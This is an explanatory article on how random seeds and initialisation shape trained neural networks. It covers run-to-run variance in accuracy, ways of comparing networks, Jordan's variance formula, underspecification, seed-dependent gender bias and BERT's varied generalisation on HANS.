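# How the behaviour of trained neural networks depends on random initialisation, and how far it can be predicted

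## What is random in training, and what would it mean to predict the result?

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer produces the answer, for instance a probability for each of ten kinds of object.

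A neural network's weights start as random numbers, and training changes them step by step until the network's answers fit a set of examples. Training again from different random numbers produces a different network, which is usually about as accurate as the first but makes some different mistakes. There are separate questions about how large these differences are, what causes them and whether anyone could have predicted them, and the answers all depend on exactly what is random.

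### Training as a map

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is. The loss function supplies it: a single number that grows with the gap between the network's answers and the correct ones (the squared error is a common choice). The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. For weight $i$ at step $n$, Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write the update in essence as

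$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, g_i\big(w^{(n)}, x, y\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for that weight on the example $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the software averages the slopes over a small batch of examples, a method known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Note that $g_i$ depends on the whole list of weights $w^{(n)}$ and not just on weight $i$. Change one weight and the next update of all the others changes too.

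Now put all the weights into one long vector $\theta$, with $\theta_0$ for the starting values. Collect everything else that chance decides at step $t$ into $\xi_t$, the training noise. One update is then a function $\mathcal{T}$ that takes the current weights and the current noise and returns new weights, and a training run of $T$ steps applies it $T$ times. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use this description, which amounts to

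$$\theta_T = \mathcal{T}_{\xi_T} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{T}_{\xi_2} \circ \mathcal{T}_{\xi_1}(\theta_0).$$

The architecture, the data and the learning rate are part of $\mathcal{T}$ and stay the same from run to run. Once the starting weights $\theta_0$ and every noise term $\xi_t$ are fixed, the map is deterministic and gives exactly one finished network. Kwok and colleagues fix only the noise in their experiments, so the outcome depends on the starting weights alone. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, leaves both free and treats a training procedure as a probability distribution over finished networks, from which each run draws one.

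### Where the randomness comes in

The starting weights are the most obvious source of randomness in training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists several others. Software shuffles the training examples, so the batches differ between runs. Data augmentation alters examples at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring a picture. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. The hardware is another source, because many fast library routines do not perform their arithmetic in the same way each time, so the rounding errors differ. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. They could switch the effect off in cuDNN, the library they tested, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%.

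Apart from the hardware effects, these sources usually take their numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that produces the same long sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Bethard (2022) warns in *We need to talk about random seeds* that reusing a seed does not always reproduce the same network, especially on graphics processors, because the seed does not control rounding differences. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all the algorithmic randomness removed, runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) produced identical predictions, while runs on accelerators still showed some differences because of hardware nondeterminism.

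A single seed often controls several sources of randomness at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference between models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares models trained from different seeds in Pythia, a family of language models released for research. Each seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so either could explain a difference between two of these models. Summers and Dinneen give each source its own seed and vary one at a time. To test the starting weights, they train 100 networks from 100 different starts, with the same shuffling and deterministic arithmetic every time. The arithmetic has to be deterministic because changing the last digit of a single weight is enough to make training produce a different network.

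"Initialisation" can refer to the scale of the starting weights or to their random draw. Each weight is usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The designer chooses the curve's width, called the initialisation scale, which is the same for every run. A common recipe gives the weights of a neuron with $n$ inputs a variance of $2/n$. The random draw is the particular set of numbers that a seed produces. Doubling the scale with the same seed doubles every weight, while changing the seed gives different weights of the same typical size.

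The random draw of initial weights affects a network's accuracy even before training. Jordan tested 60,000 untrained image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing gets 10% right, but some of the networks got 14% and others only 6%.

The scale can matter far more than that, or not at all. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 at 25 scales, with ten seeds at each. Their measure, initialisation memory, averages a score $m$ (here test accuracy) over the seeds $s$ at each scale $\sigma$ and takes the gap between the best scale and the worst:

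$$\text{Mem} = \max_\sigma \mathbb{E}_s[m(\sigma,s)] - \min_\sigma \mathbb{E}_s[m(\sigma,s)].$$

Under plain SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initialisation scale to 58.6% at the largest, a gap the paper gives as 26.5 percentage points. Under a well-tuned recipe the gap was zero. This measure averages over seeds, which removes the effect of the random draw, so a gap of zero means only that networks started at different scales are equally accurate on average. Two seeds could still produce networks that answer quite differently.

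The same caution applies to Stein and Raidl's view that the initialisation strategy matters more than the precise starting values. Their evidence is about speed of convergence and test error, and doesn't show how the random draw of those values affects individual answers.

### Different weights, same function

Comparing two finished networks looks easy: subtract one list of weights from the other. A very small example shows why this fails. Take a network with one input $x$ and two neurons, each of which passes on its weighted input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In network A the neurons have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 2 and 3, so the network computes

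$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, -x).$$

An input of 1 gives 2, and an input of −1 gives 3. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with input weights −1 and 1 and output weights 3 and 2, so it computes the same function. But the two lists of weights, (1, −1, 2, 3) and (−1, 1, 3, 2), are about 3.2 apart, and the network halfway between them has input weights of zero, so it outputs zero for every input.

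Any layer has this symmetry, and the number of equivalent orderings grows very fast with the number of neurons. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Nothing makes training from two random draws arrive at the same ordering, so a large distance between the trained weights is weak evidence that the networks behave differently.

### Levels of difference and how to measure them

At the level of the weights, a more informative measure than distance is the loss barrier. Draw a straight line between the two weight vectors, compute the loss along it, and find where it rises furthest above what one would get by blending the two end values in proportion. In the notation of Kwok and colleagues, with $\ell$ for the loss, the barrier is

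$$\sup_{\alpha \in (0,1)} \ \ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta').$$

A barrier near zero indicates that both networks lie in one connected region of low loss. For networks A and B above, suppose the training data are just the two points already given (1 should give 2, −1 should give 3). Both networks have a loss of zero, but at the midpoint between them the squared errors are 4 and 9, so the barrier is their mean, 6.5, even though A and B compute the same function. Putting B's neurons back in A's order removes the barrier. For this reason, Kwok and colleagues also compute barriers after using an algorithm to search for a good reordering. The search can miss the best reordering, so the barrier it finds is only an upper limit on the barrier that the best one would leave.

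One level up are the internal representations, meaning the activity that a set of inputs produces in some middle layer. Write this as a table $R$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey several dozen ways to compare two such tables, which differ mostly in what they ignore. Nearly all ignore the order of the columns. A widely used one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), also ignores rotations and overall size. Its linear version, with each column shifted to mean zero, is

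$$\text{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\lVert R'^{\top} R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top}R\rVert_F \, \lVert R'^{\top}R'\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when the tables match up to those changes. Kwok and colleagues convert it to an angle, so that 0 means the same representation and $\pi/2$ an unrelated one.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. If the outputs differ clearly, however, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

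Most published comparisons use the average score, usually accuracy on a test set. This is the coarsest level of comparison, and it hides differences in how models classify individual inputs. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two decision boundaries through the same set of points. Both misclassify the same share of points, but they give different answers for every point between them.

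Disagreement, sometimes called churn, is the share of test inputs on which two networks give different answers. Suppose two classifiers each answer ten yes-or-no questions, A gets questions 3 and 7 wrong, and B gets 7 and 9 wrong. Both are 80% accurate, but they differ on 3 and 9, so their disagreement is 20%. If they had made the same two mistakes, it would be zero, and if they had no mistakes in common, it would be 40%. Equal accuracy on yes-or-no questions therefore limits disagreement to at most twice the error rate but does not determine it. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) gives an invented example at this limit, of two models that are each 60% accurate but whose predictions match on only 20% of inputs. The paper also reports results for a real language model, RoBERTa-large, trained from five seeds. Pairs of runs matched on 98.1%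 of answers in a sentiment task and on 67.6% in COPA, a small test of cause and effect.

Disagreement looks only at the top answer. Many networks, language models above all, output a whole probability distribution, and there the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over possible next words $s$ it is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

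Suppose one model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both prefer the same word, so disagreement is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). It is 0.31 if the two models swap roles, so the direction has to be stated or averaged over. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) average KL divergence over pairs of seeds and many contexts. They prefer it to correlation because two untrained models both output nearly uniform probabilities, and so are almost identical, but their small deviations from uniform are uncorrelated. KL divergence can also reveal a run that went wrong. In the Pythia comparison, two of the nine additional seeds of the 410-million-parameter model had a high KL divergence from the rest, and both had suffered sudden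 jumps in loss during training.

The remaining level is behaviour on inputs unlike those in the training data, which can be compared using the same measures as before. Klabunde and colleagues note that high similarity on a given test set may just reflect easy questions, and that inputs from outside the training distribution tend to amplify differences. Two runs that look interchangeable on the test set may therefore behave differently on other inputs.

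### Three kinds of prediction

"Can the outcome be predicted?" could be at least three different questions, and each can be asked at any of these levels.

The most modest goal is to predict the distribution of outcomes over runs, including the mean accuracy, the spread and how often a run goes badly, without predicting which seeds will do well. With enough compute, one can estimate this distribution by repeating the training many times. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments 100 times each and found that the scores often do not follow a bell curve. A mean and standard deviation may then fail to reveal the bad runs. Jordan looks for a way to estimate the variance of a training procedure without repeating it, and derives a formula for the two-class case.

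Predicting the outcome of one run from its draw is much more ambitious. Stein and Raidl observe that researchers have a complete description of the process and still find it hard to anticipate, even qualitatively, what a given initialisation strategy will do. Anyone with the code, the data, $\theta_0$ and the noise can get the outcome by running the training with deterministic arithmetic, but that is not a forecast, because a useful prediction has to take less computation than the training it replaces. Reservoirs are attractive for this reason. They are recurrent networks whose random weights stay fixed while only an output layer is fitted, so one regression replaces the long chain of updates.

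There is also a limit that no cleverness removes. If the forecaster knows the draw but not the noise, the variance of any score $m$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(m) = \text{Var}_{\theta_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[m \mid \theta_0]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[\text{Var}(m \mid \theta_0)\big].$$

Only the part before the plus sign can be predicted from the starting weights. The rest comes from shuffling, augmentation and other noise, and if it dominates, we could predict little of the result even with exact knowledge of the starting weights.

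One can also predict the outcome of a run from its early training, using the weights $\theta_t$ after a small part of the run or just the loss so far. Kwok and colleagues give some reason to think this is easier. They train a network up to step $t$, copy it, disturb one copy slightly, and finish training both with identical noise. Disturbances at the very start lead to large loss barriers between the finished networks, but the same disturbances made 0.5% of the way through lead to much smaller ones. Something about the final network therefore seems to settle early, though it is less clear how much, because even pairs with no barrier between them still differed in their representations.

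## How much do accuracy and predictions vary between runs?

Most researchers can afford only a few runs of the same training, which gives a poor idea of the spread. Jordan had far more to work with. Besides his 60,000 untrained networks, he trained 60,000 for 4 epochs, 60,000 for 16 and 60,000 for 64, where an epoch is one pass through the training examples. All of them are nine-layer image classifiers for CIFAR-10, and within each training length only the random seed differs. Their accuracy on the 10,000 test images spread as follows, in percentage points:

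| Epochs | Standard deviation | Best run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

Longer training narrows the spread in accuracy between runs, but after 64 epochs it is still large enough to affect comparisons between methods. The average run reached 94.42% accuracy and the best run exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors. For most of the time that researchers have competed on CIFAR-10, the two best methods differed by less than one percentage point, so a lucky seed could easily be mistaken for a better method.

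### Lucky seeds do not stay lucky

A network that scores above 95% may be better than the others, or it may just happen to suit the 10,000 test images. To find out which, Jordan split the test set in half and scored every network on both halves. If some networks are better, the ones that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

After short training, runs that score well on one half of the test images also tend to score well on the other half. After 64 epochs this connection almost disappears. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training many times and keeping the best scorer would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images.

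This makes sense if a network's errors on different images have nothing to do with each other. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test image $i$ wrong. If errors are independent, each run amounts to tossing $n$ coins, one per image, each with its own bias $\varepsilon_i$. The variance of the test error between runs is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

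Only images that some runs get right and others get wrong add to this sum, so all the variance comes from them.

The assumption fits the 64-epoch networks closely. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of them and another by 60.7%. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145%, close to the actual 0.149%. For 4-epoch networks, however, it gives 0.22%, while the actual value is 0.56%. Errors after short training must tend to occur together, so some of these networks are worse than others overall.

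### Separating luck from quality

We usually want to know a network's error rate on the whole population of images from which the test set was drawn. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but Jordan found a way to estimate how much it varies between runs.

The variance of an average has two ingredients: the variance of each term and the covariance of each pair of terms. Independence sets the covariances to zero. If some networks really are better than others, the covariances are positive on average, because a better network is less likely to fail on either image of a pair. In fact, the average covariance over random pairs of images equals the variance of the true error rate exactly. So one can take the observed variance, subtract the part that independent errors would produce, and rescale slightly:

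$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

where $\text{err}_S$ is a run's error rate on the test set $S$. For 64 epochs, the rounded figures above give $0.149^2 - 0.145^2 \approx 0.0012$, and the square root is 0.034%. Jordan's estimate from the full data is 0.033%, which corresponds to a variance 20 times smaller than the one on the test set. For 4 epochs the estimate is 0.52%, so most of the spread there reflects real differences in quality.

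The estimator needs many runs because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With 100 runs, the uncertainty in the observed variance would be about 14%, while the part Jordan is trying to isolate is only about 5% of that variance.

### A formula for the variance

When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy was below 0.01%, because the loss of such a model has a single minimum and every run ends up there. A neural network's loss can have many minima, so its predictions can vary between runs, but this doesn't explain how much its test accuracy varies.

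Jordan's explanation relies on a property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021, called class-wise calibration. Take all the images that 30 to 40% of runs label "cat". If the training procedure is calibrated, 30 to 40% of those images really are cats. More generally, for every class $c$ and every share $q$,

$$P\big(y = c \mid \text{a share } q \text{ of runs answers } c\big) = q.$$

This is a property of the whole collection of runs, not of a single network's confidence. It is an empirical finding that holds approximately for standard training, and it may not hold for a new training procedure or a different kind of test data.

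For yes-or-no questions, the rest is short. Consider the inputs to which a share $q$ of runs answers yes. By calibration, yes is the correct answer for a share $q$ of these inputs. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it answers yes when the truth is no, which has probability $q(1-q)$, or if it answers no when the truth is yes, which has probability $(1-q)q$. The error rate on these inputs is therefore $2q(1-q)$. Now look at one input at a time. Whichever answer is correct, the variance between runs of being right or wrong is $q(1-q)$, exactly half the error rate. Averaging over all inputs and dividing by $n$ for a test set of $n$ examples gives

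$$\text{Var}(\text{err}_S) \approx \frac{\text{err}}{2n}$$

where $\text{err}$ is the average error rate of the procedure. The approximation leaves out the variance of the true error rate, which is small for well-trained networks.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% on 10,000 examples. The variance of its error rate between runs is $0.05/20{,}000 = 2.5\times10^{-6}$, so the standard deviation is about 0.16%. Calculating this doesn't require training a second network. The usual binomial assumption, that every example is equally likely to be misclassified, would give 0.22%, which is too high because real test sets mix easy examples with hard ones.

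Jordan tested the formula on 511 binary classification tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways. The formula's predictions explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks, and their mean squared error was 70 times smaller than under the binomial assumption.

With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance, $\text{err}/(nk)$ for $k$ classes. For the original ten-class task, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.075%, about half of what Jordan observed. The variance on that task also depends on more than the error rate. Removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance was 3.5 times higher without augmentation than with fewer images.

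From the same assumption, we can also work out how often two runs disagree. For a yes-or-no question, two random runs give different answers with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is also the error rate. Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals the error rate for any number of classes, provided calibration holds. This is roughly what happens on CIFAR-10, where pairs of Jordan's networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images after 128 epochs (changing a single starting weight had almost the same effect). The error rate after 64 epochs was 5.58%. Two runs therefore give different answers for about one new image in twenty, even though accuracy hardly varies between runs.

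### When some runs really are better

Jordan found exceptions to this reassuring result about accuracy. One is fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from a large amount of data trains a little longer on a small new task. Fine-tuning is an exception even though one might expect less variation when every run starts from the same pretrained weights and the seed determines little more than the initial weights of a new output layer and the order of the examples.

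He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each on MRPC, where the task is to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test-set accuracy was 0.80 points for the smaller BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After removing the effect of the finite test set, he estimated 0.21 and 2.08. The difference in squares implies that this effect contributes about 0.8 points in both cases, so nearly all of the extra variation in BERT-large comes from real differences between the fine-tuned models. BERT-large's test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between runs.

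Whether it helps to pick the best seeds seems to depend on the model. Banerjee and colleagues report that Dodge and colleagues beat previously reported validation results by 7% when they fine-tuned BERT with many seeds. Jordan's results suggest that selecting seeds helps BERT-large. For BERT-base, it mostly overfits the validation set. The top 15% of seeds on that set did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The instability of fine-tuning may also be avoidable. Jordan cites Mosbach and colleagues, who recommend raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training for longer at a lower rate, and correcting a bias in the optimiser.

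Fine-tuning is still unstable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a seed test with LoRA, a method that leaves a language model's original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The seed set the random starting values of one of these matrices and the order of the data. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the usual sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. If the runs differed only through independent errors on each question, the variance between them would be largest when all questions were equally hard, and even then it would only equal the sampling variance. So if the two figures measure spread in the same way, some of these runs must really have been better than others.

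The variation between runs also depends on the learning rate. Jordan trained 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks at each of several learning rates, and 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling it to 1.0 raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148% to 0.168%, but he estimates that the variance in true accuracy grew fivefold. He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that doesn't cause large differences in quality between runs.

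The other exception is when the test set differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on several test sets. It was 0.034% on the ordinary validation set, almost the same as on CIFAR-10, and 0.071% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set meant to match the original. It was much higher on sets that deliberately depart from the original: 0.179% on ObjectNet, 0.181% on ImageNet-R and 0.257% on ImageNet-Sketch. With a standard deviation as large as ImageNet-Sketch's, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ on average by more than one percentage point.

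A run's accuracy on one of these sets was mostly a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch correlated modestly with accuracy on ImageNet-R ($R^2 = 0.14$), which also contains many sketch-like images, but hardly at all with accuracy on ObjectNet ($R^2 = 0.001$). Jordan says the cause of the extra variance is unknown, but points to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis of a simple logistic model. In that model, predictions depend more on the initialisation when inputs are outside the range of the training data.

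### Language models drift apart and partly come back

Fehlauer and colleagues tracked, throughout training, the average KL divergence between language models with different seeds. They used five seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared saved copies of the models on 4,662 tokens of text (words or pieces of words).

Until about step 16, the models hardly changed, and each gave all tokens nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions converged sharply, because every model was learning how common each token is and predicting those frequencies regardless of context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, their predictions diverged sharply as the models began to use context, each in its own way. After that, they slowly converged again. This second convergence coincided with the formation of induction heads, parts of a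 network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models got better at predicting text while their predictions became less similar, a divergence that can't be seen in the loss curves.

Runs of larger models reconverged faster, while runs of the smallest models mostly levelled off and finished about as far apart as they had started. Runs came to agree fairly well on frequent tokens, but on rare ones they ended up further apart than before training. Function words such as "the" and "of" converged more than nouns, verbs and adjectives. Because function words are also frequent, Fehlauer and colleagues included both properties in one regression, which supported their main findings. Runs also agreed strongly on tokens that were very easy for the finished model to predict. The disagreement is therefore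 concentrated in particular tokens, as it was in particular images in Jordan's work.

The pattern was broadly the same on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. A set of BERT models trained from different seeds also diverged and then reconverged, but the early phases could not be checked because there were no saved copies from before step 20,000. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning rate was still rising during the early steps, when the fastest changes happen, and that this may have affected the phases they saw.

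### Seed spread in pretraining scores

The loss at the end of pretraining varies very little between seeds. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports five runs of a 5.5-million-parameter model that changed only the starting weights and kept the data order fixed. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, averaged 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, which corresponds to about 0.003 in the loss. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports models of up to 720 million parameters trained twice with the same nominal seed, and their losses differed by up to 0.0029 between runs. The models are too different for a precise comparison, but changing the starting weights seems to change the loss about as much as repeating a run with the same seed.

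Benchmark scores can vary widely between runs even when the loss is stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds on many benchmarks, and substantial variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the initialisation changed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, were relatively stable.

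Variation between runs matters more when the effect being measured is small. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on each version. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run on the better text scored higher than every run on the other. Comparing one run of each would almost certainly have identified the better text. If the real difference had been a quarter as large, and the scores follow a bell curve, a comparison of single runs would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time.

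Pre-pretraining means briefly training a model on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training it on real text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs of each setup, most of them with models of 154 million parameters. In some setups the method helped in one run and hurt in another, even though only the randomness differed.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, got much steadier results using models with 3 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens of text. Each of their three seeds set both the starting weights and the order of the data. The average over ten benchmarks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 without pre-pretraining, and pre-pretraining raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. They suggest that larger batches help, since averaging over more examples makes each update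 less noisy. This is plausible, but their models were also much larger and they measured the gain differently, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences made the results steadier.

Even these models varied a good deal in narrower skills. Their overall BLiMP scores without pre-pretraining ranged from 79.7 to 81.3, and the effect of pre-pretraining ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed. On the part of BLiMP that tests words such as "any" and "ever", one seed scored 58.5 and the other two about 66. Some of this variation comes from within each run, because BLiMP scores rise and fall during training. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' smaller models, pre-pretraining appeared to add 2.9 points at the last step, but it slightly lowered the average score over the second half of training. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore average over six saved copies of each model.

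Repeated runs get scarce as models grow, mainly because each run takes so much compute. One of these 3-billion-parameter runs took about 1,136 GPU-hours. Pythia has ten runs at each size up to 410 million parameters, and the studies above have eight runs at 1.3 billion and three at 3 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters, but only once per configuration. None of these studies measured the spread between runs at 7 billion parameters or above, and the results from smaller models are a weak basis for extrapolation. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models agree more, but their largest model has 410 million parameters, and in Jordan's fine-tuning experiment the larger BERT varied more.

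## Do networks with equal test scores behave alike elsewhere?

Training data can determine a network's test score quite precisely without determining what the network does on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This matters when those networks behave differently on other data, because their test scores give no reason to prefer one, and something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which one training produces.

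Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days, so both fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infectious in the ten-day version and less than 5% in the two-day version. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$.

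Some failures on new data have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks improve accuracy on such pictures, so retraining would probably produce the same fault. With underspecification, a new seed may remove the fault or make it worse. Researchers can therefore detect underspecification by training the same network with several seeds, checking that the test scores nearly match, and giving every network a stress test, a set of inputs that probes for one particular weakness.

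The effect appears even in a network whose random weights never change. D'Amour and colleagues analysed the model $f_W(x) = \theta^\top \sigma(Wx)$, where the first-layer weights $W$ are random and fixed, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and training fits only the output weights $\theta$. When the network and the dataset are both very large, all draws of $W$ lead to the same error on ordinary test data. But the functions from two draws differ about as much as two functions with that error can. For any one draw, some small shift of the inputs triples the network's error but hardly affects a network with another draw. The shift has to match the draw, so an ordinary change in the data may not have this effect.

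### A stress test for stereotypes

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether language models rely on stereotypes about gender and work. They trained the 340-million-parameter version of BERT from scratch with five seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, with different seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. All 100 resulting networks did this about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90.

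For the stress test, they took a simple sentence such as "a doctor is walking" and compared it with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. The difference between the two similarity ratings,

$$\text{sim}(\text{woman}, \text{doctor}) - \text{sim}(\text{man}, \text{doctor}),$$

is zero for a network that doesn't associate the profession with either gender. They computed it for a range of professions and correlated it with the percentage of women who work in each, according to US labour statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.3 in some networks to 0.7 in others. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between entirely different types of model, so changing the seed had about as much effect as changing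 the type of model.

Test score was only weakly correlated with reliance on gender, so choosing the network with the best score would hardly help. The rank correlation was 0.21 in the similarity task and 0.08 in the pronoun task. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed. Networks that shared a pretrained model tended to rely on gender to a similar degree, especially in the pronoun task.

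D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in a medical system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten networks that differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning, and tested them on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data. Performance varied more between networks on these pictures than on the standard test set, by more than the smaller number of pictures would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the networks made predictions with almost the same confidence on each of the four familiar camera types, but with clearly different confidence on the new one.

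### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already reported a more extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the examples. On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

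They then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes reliance on crude rules of thumb. One such rule is that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words occur there. This works on many ordinary examples but fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but reverse who visited whom. The table shows accuracy on five types of pair for which the rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would get 50% right, and always following the rule would get 0%.

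| What makes the rule fail | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The seed made little difference for passives, which every network got wrong, but a large difference for the other four types, even though the same 100 networks agreed with one another on 93.1% of the standard examples. Their disagreement rate of 6.9% is well below their error rate of about 16%. The two rates would be equal if the calibration property that Jordan relied on held here. The networks evidently share many mistakes, since all 100 got the same 526 of 9,815 examples wrong. This may be because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

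McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each of their five pretrained models 20 times. Scores on the standard test were again within one percentage point of each other, but both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results on HANS. The rank correlation between the standard score and the HANS score was only 0.07.

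These two studies are old, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Later work supports the idea that the runs fall into distinct groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that, among McCoy's 100 networks, those that use syntax and those that follow the rule of thumb lie in separate regions of low loss. This suggests that the runs vary partly because they reach two different kinds of solution.

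### Abilities that only some runs acquire

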